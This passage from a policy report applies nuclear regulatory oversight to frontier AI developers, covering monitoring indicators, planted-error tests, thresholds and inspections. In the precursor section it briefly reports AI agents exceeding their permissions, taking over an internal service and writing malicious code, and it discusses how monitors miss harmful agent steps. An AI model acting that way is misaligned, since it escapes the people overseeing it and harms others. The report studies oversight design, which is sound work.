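The share of a company's computing power used for autonomous research resembles a reactor's hours of operation. It indicates how much of this research is taking place, but not how well the company supervises it. Overseers could therefore use it to help calculate a rate of serious defects. Ten defects would be a higher rate at a company that uses 5% of its computing power for autonomous research than at an equally large one that uses 60%. Overseers would also need the absolute amount, because a company could double both its total computing power and its autonomous research without changing the share.

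#### The share of outputs a person examines

The other auditable figure is the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. This measures a safeguard, and a developer could calculate it from review records. It has a weakness that this invented example illustrates, in which the same 20 reviewers each have 500 hours a quarter:

| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from AI research | 20,000 | 80,000 |
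| Share a person examines | 50% | 50% |
| Outputs examined | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Time for each | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Serious errors spotted in examined work | 60% | 20% |
| Serious errors caught overall | 30% | 10% |

The reported share stays at 50% while the chance of catching a serious error falls by two-thirds. ARI anticipates this problem and proposes pairing the share with a test of whether oversight is meaningful. One condition is that a supervisor can still assess each distinct action given the volume and speed of the AI's output. Others concern whether people can and do intervene before the work is used, whether they have enough information, and whether the review rules give them real control.

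These conditions are sensible but call for judgment, so inspectors would have to apply them. An overseer could also measure the table's most important row by hiding known errors in the work reviewers examine and recording how many they catch. As with filters, the overseer should choose the errors, and the reviewers shouldn't know which outputs contain them. Staff would have to remove the errors before anyone used the work.

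The filings would be confidential, and public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight. Under ARI's proposal, the government could not penalize a developer solely for a truthful disclosure, but it would penalize knowingly false statements. This is the right incentive because the reported figures will look worse as automation spreads.

#### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer that fails to send a required document faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

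The law covers the right subject, but it doesn't prescribe any figures. Two companies could comply with summaries that have nothing in common, and one could report less often than the other. The provision also covers only a summary of the developer's assessment, and the two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest how much nuance a summary can lose. Delaney and colleagues' guide could supply a common format, though it is voluntary. Requiring even two figures, such as the share of AI-written code that nobody reviews and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, would make the summaries much more useful.

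### Figures without limits

Developers have begun to publish some of these numbers voluntarily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's R&D work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. OpenAI has published figures on how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often they have to intervene in an agent's work.

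Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of these numbers that would trigger limits. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether 26% is acceptable, or what would happen at 50%. Reactor owners report figures that look harmless on their own, but everyone knows in advance that a fourth scram in 7,000 hours turns a plant White. How an overseer might choose such a level for AI is a separate problem.

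Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the published figures don't measure whether staff understand what their models produce. Someone can approve a program after checking only that it runs. In one randomized experiment they cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

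#### How a comprehension audit would work

The proposed remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it. They then question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but somebody in the group must understand each key aspect.

The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, how the program behaves and the process that produced it, as well as good familiarity with the main findings. They don't expect anyone to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

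If the group fails the audit, its members stop developing the contribution and any release that depends on it until they fix the problems. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release its work. Unlike the published figures, the audit therefore has a consequence that everyone knows in advance.

The audits have another advantage for these two domains. The auditor examines the model's developers, and the model's awareness of being evaluated doesn't affect what they can explain at a whiteboard. The developers will know they are being examined, but the audits are partly meant to make them study.

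These audits call for caution, however, because researchers can fully understand a dangerous change and still approve it. The grade also depends on the auditor's judgment, which was the problem with the NRC's old ratings. The samples would be small, too. If auditors examine 20 contributions in a quarter and 18 pass, the score is 90%, but the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits but don't report trying them at a frontier developer. The audits are worth trying mainly as inspections, with the pass rate as a by-product.

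### Grading automated research

| Test | Computing power on autonomous work | Outputs a person examines | Planted errors that reviewers catch | Comprehension audits passed | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | No, it measures activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it measures the hazard |
| Rate | Share of total | Share of outputs | Per planted error | Per audit | Multiple of an earlier pace |
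| Quarterly reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a small sample | Doubtful |
| Self-revealing | Mostly, from computing records | Mostly, from review records | No | No | No |
| Known risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Yes, with access to records | Partly, since records don't measure attention | Yes | Yes | Yes, at great cost |
| **Grade** | **Outside the grid** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Partial** | **Outside the grid** |

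Automated research gets a partial grade. The planted-error test deserves the most weight because it measures attention as well as coverage. Unlike a good result on a reactor indicator, a good result here applies only to the models and volume of work that existed when the developer compiled it, so the overseer should ask for new figures whenever a substantially stronger model starts doing research.

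For loss of control, the controls around a model get a grade of "partial", and an overseer can test them in much the same way as other safeguards and barriers. The model's own tendencies get a "none". Developers should still run the staged tests, because a bad result is informative and an overseer could reasonably tighten controls in response. A good result isn't informative, so an overseer should never relax controls because of one.

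## Setting thresholds without a risk model or a long record

Knowing that a monitor covers 97% of agent activity is of little use until someone decides what should happen at 96% or 90%. When the NRC set thresholds for reactors, it had data from about 100 of them and computer models of how they might fail. An overseer of AI developers has only a handful of companies and a few years of incidents to draw on, and no model for estimating the chance of catastrophe from a monitor's failures. It can still set thresholds, but it will need other grounds for them, as the NRC did for several of its own.

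### How the NRC drew its lines

The NRC wanted Green–White thresholds that about 95% of plants could meet. To find them, the staff generally used charts from the Nuclear Energy Institute showing the worst value each plant had recorded on each indicator. They counted how many plants were over a threshold and ignored how far over they were. If they had used the obvious alternative, the average plus two standard deviations, a few very bad plants would have raised the threshold and made it easier for those same plants to meet.

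A threshold set this way reflects what most plants could manage in the 1990s. The scram threshold is still 3, but US reactors now have about half as many scrams as they did then, so fewer plants presumably exceed it.

To set the higher thresholds, the staff and their contractors ran 13 plant risk models, and the institute supplied results from 12 more. The analysts varied one input, such as the number of scrams a year, until the core damage frequency rose by 1 in 100,000 a year for the White–Yellow threshold and by 1 in 10,000 a year for the Yellow–Red threshold. For some indicators, even a large change barely affected the result, so the staff had to find another basis for those thresholds.

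The NRC had no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it took these amounts partly from its guidelines for owners who want to change a plant's license terms. Under those guidelines, an increase in risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year isn't acceptable. The staff reasoned that an uncorrected decline in performance amounts to a permanent change in the plant.

Core damage frequency is useful mainly because it lets analysts convert a scram, a broken pump or an inspector's finding into the same unit and compare them. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for effects on public health, although core damage does not necessarily harm the public, since the containment may still hold. The NRC also uses a second measure, the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, with limits ten times lower.

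### The same calculation for AI incidents

The arithmetic behind the higher lines is simple if risk rises in proportion to the number of events:

*extra events a year at the line = allowed increase in yearly risk ÷ chance that one event leads to disaster*

Suppose each scram carries a 5-in-a-million chance of core damage. Two extra scrams a year would then reach the first threshold (0.00001 ÷ 0.000005) and 20 would reach the second (0.0001 ÷ 0.000005), a gap of 18 scrams. The NRC's actual thresholds are 6 and 25 scrams, a gap of 19, so the assumed chance is about right.

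Now suppose the event is an AI agent exceeding its permissions. Nobody knows the chance that such an incident leads to a catastrophe, and a reasonable person might put it anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000:

| Chance that one incident leads to catastrophe | Incidents at the first line | Incidents at the second line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 a year | 1,000 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 a year | 100 a year |
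| 1 in 100,000 | 1 a year | 10 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 years |

California's lawsuit alleges about 80 losses of control. If they had all happened in one year, OpenAI would be below the first threshold in the top row and at about 8,000 times the first threshold in the bottom row.

Choosing a compromise between the five rows doesn't help much. The middle row allows one incident a year, but an overseer who thinks all five rows equally likely should use the average chance instead. That average is about 1 in 4,500, because the worst row outweighs all the others, and it gives a threshold of one incident every 22 years. Every large developer would probably exceed that threshold immediately and stay above it, so it couldn't help an overseer decide where to send inspectors.

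The allowed increase in risk is uncertain too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits from other industries. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of a plant killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a damaged reactor core, so the NRC's 1 in 100,000 may be too generous. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the figure, because it involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much safety should cost. Better science would narrow the range in the table's first column, but someone would still have to choose the figure.

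### Weighting near misses

In a count of incidents, a trivial one has the same weight as a near-disaster. The NRC has a separate program that tells them apart by identifying *accident sequence precursors*, which are events or faults that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen the event reports that plant owners submit, then analyze the ones that look serious. If something disrupted the plant's operation, they enter the event into the plant's risk model, with whatever failed marked as failed, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted operation, they calculate how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken generator raises a plant's core damage frequency from 2 in 100,000 a year to 6 in 100,000.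 If the fault lasts three months, it adds a quarter of the yearly increase of 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000.

A fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. The NRC calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. Most ordinary scrams fall below the precursor cutoff because all the safety equipment worked.

Even with a risk model, the list of precursors depends partly on convention, because the cutoff for upsets is higher at some plants than at others. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused a scram and cut off-site power to half of its safety equipment. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, estimates the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. That was below Waterford's own cutoff of 18 in a million, so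 the event didn't count as a precursor. A loss of off-site power at South Texas that July did count, even though the chance of core damage was lower, at 4 in a million.

King reports that the yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and the result is essentially the same after allowing for reactors that closed. Most of the fall probably came early, because Hunter found no significant trend from 2015 to 2024. King used the decline to support cutting inspections. But the fleet improved under the longer inspection hours, so the trend is weak evidence that it will stay as safe with shorter ones.

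Weighting precursors by risk matters more than counting them. Of the 74 precursors Hunter lists for the decade, two, both losses of off-site power, account for about 65% of the total risk. An overseer who only counted events would have given those two less than 3% of the attention.

#### A rough version for AI

No AI overseer can calculate such a probability, but it can record which defense finally stopped each incident. This scale is original:

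| Level | What stopped the incident | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automatic safeguard | A sandbox blocks an agent's connection |
| 2 | The developer's staff | OpenAI shuts down the internal service its agents had taken over |
| 3 | Someone outside the developer | A volunteer refuses an agent's malicious code in the AISI case |
| 4 | Nobody | The agents finish, fail or lose interest |

The Hugging Face break-in belongs at level 3 or 4, depending on whether the victim's defenders or the agents themselves ended it.

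An overseer could give each level ten times the weight of the one below, as the NRC does with its colors. Thirty incidents at level 1 would then score 30, and one incident at level 3 would score 100. The weights are guesses, and a higher level doesn't always mean more danger, since a weak agent might go unnoticed and do nothing. But the scale at least directs attention to the right cases, and developers could apply it to incidents they have already logged. It also makes the score less sensitive to better monitoring, because most of the extra incidents a new monitor finds will probably be minor.

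### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a monitor flags all 1,000 harmful steps planted in a test. By the rule that applies to filter tests, its true miss rate could still be about 0.3%. If the trials are independent, a monitor with miss rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^1,000 chance of catching every step, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A monitor with a higher miss rate would probably have missed at least one. At a 0.3% miss rate, the monitor would miss about 3,000 of every million harmful steps.

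The same rule is useless for catastrophes. If five developers go four years without causing one, that record of 20 developer-years is still consistent with a rate of about 15% a year for each. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 developer-years. A fleet of 95 reactors would have to run for more than 3,000 years to show the same thing, which is why the NRC relies on risk models for its higher thresholds.

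Small samples also cause trouble when a test does find failures. Suppose White begins at more than 5 misses in 1,000 trials. One developer has a true miss rate of 0.3% and another 0.8%:

| | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| White begins above | 5 misses | 50 misses |
| Chance that the better developer is White | 8% | Below 0.1% |
| Chance that the worse developer is Green | 19% | Below 0.1% |

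When tests are cheap, as they are for filters and monitors, the overseer should require more of them. Other tests, such as staged thefts of model weights, are too expensive to repeat 10,000 times. They can't establish a precise failure rate, so the threshold has to be a small number of failures.

### A developer's own past

The overseer can always compare a developer's figures with that developer's earlier ones. Definitions and software vary less within one company over time than between companies, and the overseer needs only a couple of years of figures.

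Suppose a developer has averaged four agent incidents a quarter, and the indicator turns White when a quarter has more than eight. If the true rate stays at four, chance alone will turn the indicator White in about 2% of quarters. But if the true rate doubles to eight, the indicator will turn White in only about 41% of quarters. The overseer would need about two and a half quarters on average to notice the change, and by then the developer might be running a different model.

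The method also gives more lenient thresholds to developers with worse starting records. A developer that averaged 40 incidents a quarter would get a threshold above 50, while its more careful rival would be rated White at nine. If the overseer updates the average every quarter, a company that gets slightly worse each time may never cross its threshold. The overseer should fix the starting period and change it only when better monitoring means the old figures can't be compared with new ones.

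Comparing a developer's current figures with its past ones is a good way to detect sudden deterioration, especially in measures such as monitoring coverage or time to review an alert. The comparison can't show whether the starting level was acceptable.

### A handful of peers

Comparing developers with each other corrects for some of this, but there are too few of them for the NRC's 95% method. An overseer would need 59 developers to be 95% sure of including at least one from the worst 5%.

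The alternative, a threshold set at the average plus two standard deviations, does not work for a group of five developers because no figure can exceed it. A worse figure also raises the threshold, by increasing both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose the five report 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 incidents per million agent-hours. The average is 4 and the standard deviation about 4.5, which puts the threshold at about 13, above even the worst developer's 12.

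Setting the threshold at a multiple of the median works better, because one developer with a bad figure can't move it. The choice of multiple is arbitrary, but three times the median here is 6, and the worst developer is well over that.

Peer comparison can only identify a developer that differs from the others, so if all five developers leave the same gap in their sandboxes, all five will look normal. The NRC guarded against this by entering its Green–White thresholds into the risk models and checking that the added risk stayed below 1 in 100,000. An AI overseer has no such check, so it should combine peer comparison with at least one standard that doesn't depend on the industry's performance.

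### Risk models built on expert judgment

Researchers have started to build risk models for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how reactor risk models draw on operating history, component tests and expert judgment. AI has little operating history and few component tests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early models must rely heavily on experts, and notes that the NRC has used expert estimates successfully. However, the NRC's experts could draw on decades of experience with similar machines.

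The most detailed attempt so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage without AI and then how much AI would add:

*yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

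In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 50%, the total rises about fivefold, to $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert whose estimates of all four factors are 50% too high will overestimate the total about fivefold.

Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They judged what an AI's score on two sets of hacking tasks would mean for real attacks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked it.

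Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover the other scenarios with fewer resources. For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'. Thresholds based on the two groups' estimates could therefore differ in strictness by a factor of ten, and nobody knows which group is more accurate.

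In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the experts' tendency to give ranges that were too narrow, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

More data would fix only some of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. The number of pairs of inputs that might be related grows from 10 in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. Comparing against a world without AI is also getting harder, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways nobody records.

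Another problem for an overseer is that these risk models mostly link an AI model's capabilities to harm, while a performance threshold needs a link from a developer's failures to harm. A proposal by Jackson and colleagues, which the workshop paper also reviews, comes closer because it includes defensive measures in a network of causes and effects. But the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and experts would have to supply many of them.

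Expert-built risk models are still useful for ranking safeguards. If several groups of experts agree that most attacks fail at one particular step, the safeguards around that step deserve the strictest thresholds, even if the groups' estimates of total damage differ tenfold. Koessler and colleagues similarly think risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that fixed risk limits could tempt people to produce artificially low estimates. For that reason, a developer shouldn't build the risk model used to set its own thresholds.

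### Limits that follow from the defense itself

Some thresholds can be set without estimating probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that nuclear engineers also check whether safety systems can meet fixed criteria, such as a maximum fuel temperature, under worst-case assumptions.

For AI, the time it takes to transfer model weights out limits how long a developer can take to stop a theft, however likely an attempt is. An agent monitor likewise has to raise the alarm before a harmful step takes effect.

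These limits come from comparing two measurable times, so they are easier to defend than any estimate of risk. They also tighten automatically when thieves find better compression or agents get faster. However, someone has to choose the worst case, and a thief may think of a worse one. The limits apply mainly where a defender is racing an attacker, so they don't suit figures such as drill participation.

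### Choosing a line for the response it triggers

For everything else, the overseer can first decide how it would respond to a bad reading, then set the threshold to match. The NRC's principles allow this when staff can't tie a threshold to risk, and call for setting it at the level that triggers the regulatory response the problem needs.

The NRC has set thresholds for several indicators with little data. It had no usable history of how many emergency staff took part in drills, so experts from the NRC and the industry agreed on a threshold of 80%. Some inspectors thought this was too lenient to be meaningful, and the NRC decided to test it in practice. The agency used professional judgment to set the limits for out-of-service emergency equipment.

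An AI overseer could start with lines like these, which are original and untested:

| Measure | White: check the developer's own analysis | Yellow: investigate independently |
|---|---|---|
| Times an agent monitor was down for over an hour with agents running and no substitute, per quarter | 1 | 3 |
| Thefts that succeeded, out of the last four staged | 1 | 2 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | Below 80% | Below 60% |

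One successful staged theft is enough for White because it is worth an inspector's time to find out why nobody stopped it, whatever the underlying rate. A second successful theft suggests that the repair didn't work or that there is another hole, so the developer's own account is no longer enough. The monitor row uses the NRC's one-and-three pattern for emergency equipment but shortens the 168-hour limit, because agents can do a great deal in a week. The percentages for planted errors, which are based on the drill participation thresholds, are the weakest entries, and the overseer should replace them once it has real results.

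How strict a line is should depend partly on how much harm a false alarm does. If five developers each report eight measures a quarter, the overseer gets 40 readings. A line that a good developer crosses by chance 5% of the time would cause about two unnecessary inspections a quarter. That is tolerable if an inspection takes a week, but not if crossing the line stops a company's research. NRC guidance on performance-based regulation calls for more cautious levels where uncertainty is greater. For AI, this suggests strict lines with a mild first response, and no Red lines for these measures, just as the NRC has none for its drill scores.

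An AI overseer should expect to set some thresholds wrong. In March 1999 the NRC relaxed its proposed limit on the time emergency generators could be out of service from 2.5% to 3.8%. A year later, after reviewing the plants' data, it restored the 2.5% limit. It also tightened the limit on unplanned power changes from eight to six. It made both corrections before the scheme took effect at every plant. An AI overseer could collect figures for a year before any threshold had consequences, and publish its reasons for each threshold so that developers and critics could challenge them.

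## Overseeing what no indicator covers

An indicator can stay Green for years because a company is careful, or because the indicator can't detect what is going wrong. Inspectors are supposed to find out which. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, they failed, partly because the NRC already thought the plant was doing well.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel and the pressurized cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. Tubes that pass through the lid had cracked and leaked cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. The acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, probably over several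 years, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

The plant's official results showed no sign of this. According to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant a month after the discovery to present its assessment of the previous year. Davis-Besse was in the best column of the Action Matrix, so its indicator for coolant leakage must have been Green while coolant was leaking through the lid.

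That indicator measures leakage in gallons, but even a small leak can do great damage if the acid stays on the steel. NEI's later guideline also limits the indicator to leakage from sources that staff have identified. GAO found that FirstEnergy had not correctly identified the source of the acid deposits. If the same rule applied in 2002, the indicator did not include this dangerous leak.

The NRC's inspectors had better evidence. They knew of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with acid, and during a refueling shutdown in 2000 the resident inspector was shown rust and acid on the lid. But they didn't know what these signs could mean, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have known. The NRC had known for years that boric acid could corrode reactor parts and that such tubes could crack, but it didn't consider either problem urgent and hadn't fully covered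 them in its inspections.

The NRC also missed a chance to close the plant sooner. In August 2001, after another plant found large cracks in similar tubes, it asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, then settled for mid-February. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they used the guidelines for changes to a plant's license, which are also the basis for some of the indicator thresholds. GAO's consultants thought the resulting risk estimate was too low and so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even that estimate exceeded the risk that the NRC generally accepts.

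Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC required owners to examine vessel lids more thoroughly, trained its inspectors to recognize acid damage, and revised its guidance for inspecting how owners find and fix problems. GAO thought these steps made another case of severe lid corrosion unlikely any time soon. But more than half of the planned actions were unfinished in March 2004, and GAO thought the NRC still had no adequate way to detect early signs that an owner's performance was declining.

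The NRC replied that watching owners so closely would amount to managing their plants. GAO answered that it only wanted the agency to analyze data for changes. The NRC (2004) also complained in a letter that the draft report lacked balance. One of its objections was that it has to rely heavily on owners for complete and accurate information. Any overseer has to do this, which is why it needs some way to notice when the information is wrong.

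### The scheme's first decade

UCS argues that the NRC's good opinion of Davis-Besse helped to sustain itself, because fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which made the plant seem to need even fewer inspections. The NRC's own task force, which UCS quotes, found that the regional office had sent its inspectors to plants with known problems and spent significantly fewer hours at Davis-Besse in 1999 than at comparable plants. Inspector positions at Davis-Besse also stayed empty for long periods.

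Suppose two plants have the same number of problems, and inspectors find one for every 100 hours they spend. A plant inspected for 2,000 hours will have 20 findings, and a plant inspected for 1,200 hours will have 12. The second plant will look 40% better only because it was inspected less, so an overseer should look at findings per hour as well as the total.

More inspection would not necessarily have been enough, because inspectors had already examined the relevant program and misjudged it. In March 2001 an NRC team reviewed Davis-Besse's program for finding and fixing its own problems, and concluded that it worked properly. In August 2002 the NRC told FirstEnergy that the reactor couldn't restart until the company had corrected that program.

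UCS also charges, more broadly, that the NRC adjusts its findings to fit the number of inspectors it has. It notes that each of the agency's four regions averaged five or six reactors outside the best column. This is weak evidence, as UCS partly admits. The regions had between 21 and 32 reactors each, so the share outside the best column ranged only from 19% to 25%, about what we would expect if plants were equally good everywhere. UCS also reports accounts from NRC insiders of managers who changed a finding's color because inspectors were scarce. These accounts are more troubling, but hard to check.

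The review also describes a success at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. When the plant's results began to slip, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. Under the scheme, the regulator sent more inspectors, who found more problems, and the owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers. So the scheme worked once a plant left the best column, but the indicators rarely caused that move. UCS cites a 2006 federal investigation that found they were Green more than 99% of the time.

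### Whether safety culture shows up in the figures

Davis-Besse is hard to reconcile with the NRC's original assumption that its indicators and baseline inspections would reveal a bad safety culture. The plant's results had all been Green, yet its system for dealing with its own problems was bad enough to keep the reactor shut.

The NRC later used formal flags for such weaknesses, but its 2014 review found that they didn't predict declining performance either. The flags may have measured the wrong things, or they may have worked by prompting plants to improve. Suppose 20% of flagged plants would have declined if nobody had acted, compared with 10% of other plants. If the warnings prevented half of the declines among flagged plants, 10% of each group would decline and the flags would appear useless. The finding fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence that culture is unimportant.

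Overseers have a reason not to give AI developers a safety-culture score. Examiners can instead ask employees in confidence whether they have raised a concern, then trace what happened to it. If a manager closed the concern without answering it, an overseer can act on that, whatever it implies about the company's culture.

### The NRC's 2025–2026 review

The NRC's staff had planned to finish redesigning the indicators before deciding which inspections were still necessary. As King explains, they dropped the wholesale redesign but still cut inspections. They kept all seven cornerstones and the existing list of inspection subjects. The cut reduces inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

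The case for the cut rests mainly on the industry's record. Besides the declines in scrams and accident precursors, King reports that the average number of indicators worse than Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Findings worse than Green fell by about 70% after 2014, while baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000. The NRC adds that some areas took a lot of inspection time but produced very few findings or safety benefits. These are fair reasons to inspect some areas less.

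But one detail in King's paper weakens the argument from indicators. Every indicator result worse than Green in the past ten years involved an upset to the plant's operation, such as a scram. The indicators for barriers and emergency drills therefore stayed Green throughout. That may be because nothing went wrong, or because those indicators are too easy to pass. Only inspections can distinguish between these explanations, and the NRC is reducing them. King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires.

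The staff treated minor findings more cautiously, because their number depends on how inspectors interpret the rules. King separates *self-revealed* findings, where a fault has already affected the plant, from those that inspectors discover. Self-revealed findings fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years, while inspectors' discoveries fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020 and then rose again. An AI overseer should also count the two kinds separately. If examiners' discoveries fall but self-revealed problems don't, the examiners are probably missing more.

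The Commission approved the changes on March 25, 2026, with some amendments. Its staff requirements memo keeps the team inspection of how owners find and fix problems, the type that misjudged Davis-Besse, but makes it smaller and narrower and schedules it every three years. The memo also calls for a later assessment of the combined effect of all the agency's changes. It lets the staff adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, but doesn't define a significant decline. The new screening rules will reduce the number of minor findings that inspectors write up, which will make one possible sign of decline harder to interpret.

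Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, raised this problem in a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They support an efficient NRC but doubt that it has properly evaluated the cumulative effect of changing so much at once, including 27 sets of rules. They asked what circumstances or thresholds would lead the agency to restore a requirement, and requested its staff's formal objections. King mentions one, a non-public objection to the new screening rules.

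Before an AI overseer cuts any inspections, it should decide what would make it restore them. If it plans to reduce inspections after two good years, the same plan should list the results that would lead it to reinstate them.

### Choosing a method for each gap

Based on the earlier grades, several subjects have no useful indicator. The table assigns each one an inspection method and adds two subjects that affect every row of the grid. The assignments are original to this report.

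| What no figure covers | Main method | What examiners would do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the public | Inspection of records | Read a sample of the operations the developer shut down, and of those it investigated and left alone |
| Thefts that nobody has noticed | Unannounced tests | Stage thefts, and search for copies of the weights that aren't on the authorized list |
| The response outside the company | Exercises | Work through an escape with officials, cloud companies and possible victims |
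| A model's own tendencies | Standing access | Follow training decisions, and read what staff wrote about odd behavior at the time |
| Employees who are afraid to speak up | Standing access | Interview staff in confidence and trace their concerns |
| Errors in the reported figures | Inspection of records | Recalculate a sample of figures from the original logs |

Records are the easiest source to use, and they suit decisions that the developer has already made. For manipulation, the most informative cases are those on which investigators took no action, because the developer doesn't publish them. Examiners who read these files at several companies could see whether one company ignores what another would ban, but not whether the manipulation had changed anyone's mind.

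Unannounced tests and attack drills like the NRC's suit defenses that depend on people paying attention. An exercise is better when several organizations must cooperate and none can test the whole response alone.

Standing access is the most intrusive method, so it should be reserved for subjects the other methods can't cover. A model's tendencies are the clearest case. By the time a developer publishes a test score, its staff have chosen the test, discussed the strange results and decided which ones matter. An examiner who is present for those discussions can learn that a team saw a worrying result and later explained it away. This shows how much the staff trust the score, though not how the model would behave outside a test.

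### Examiners with standing access

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* makes the general case for this kind of oversight. It uses *supervision* to mean oversight by government staff who have both the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. The paper accepts that this discretion is risky and would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could work. It argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

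The argument is strongest for internal deployment and automated research. Periodic inspection works well if a company changes little after the inspectors leave. People can also prepare for an inspector's questions if they know them in advance, but preparing is harder when the inspector may ask for anything. Supervision is expensive, but only a few companies train the most capable models. The argument is weaker for problems that an overseer can test from outside, such as a filter's miss rate.

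A resident inspector at a reactor can hear a pump or see rust on a lid. At an AI company, most of the equivalent evidence is in logs, internal messages and meetings, so examiners don't have to work on site, and having the right to access that evidence matters more.

ARI would have a standing federal team examine each developer, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The team would ask whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might later help with the first question, but the government would always answer the second. An incident report or a whistleblower could also trigger an extra examination.

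Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five elements that he thinks legislation should include.

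Anthropic has since announced that a METR team has started work with this kind of access and will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also describes a second arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, and acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

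The table compares these arrangements with the NRC's.

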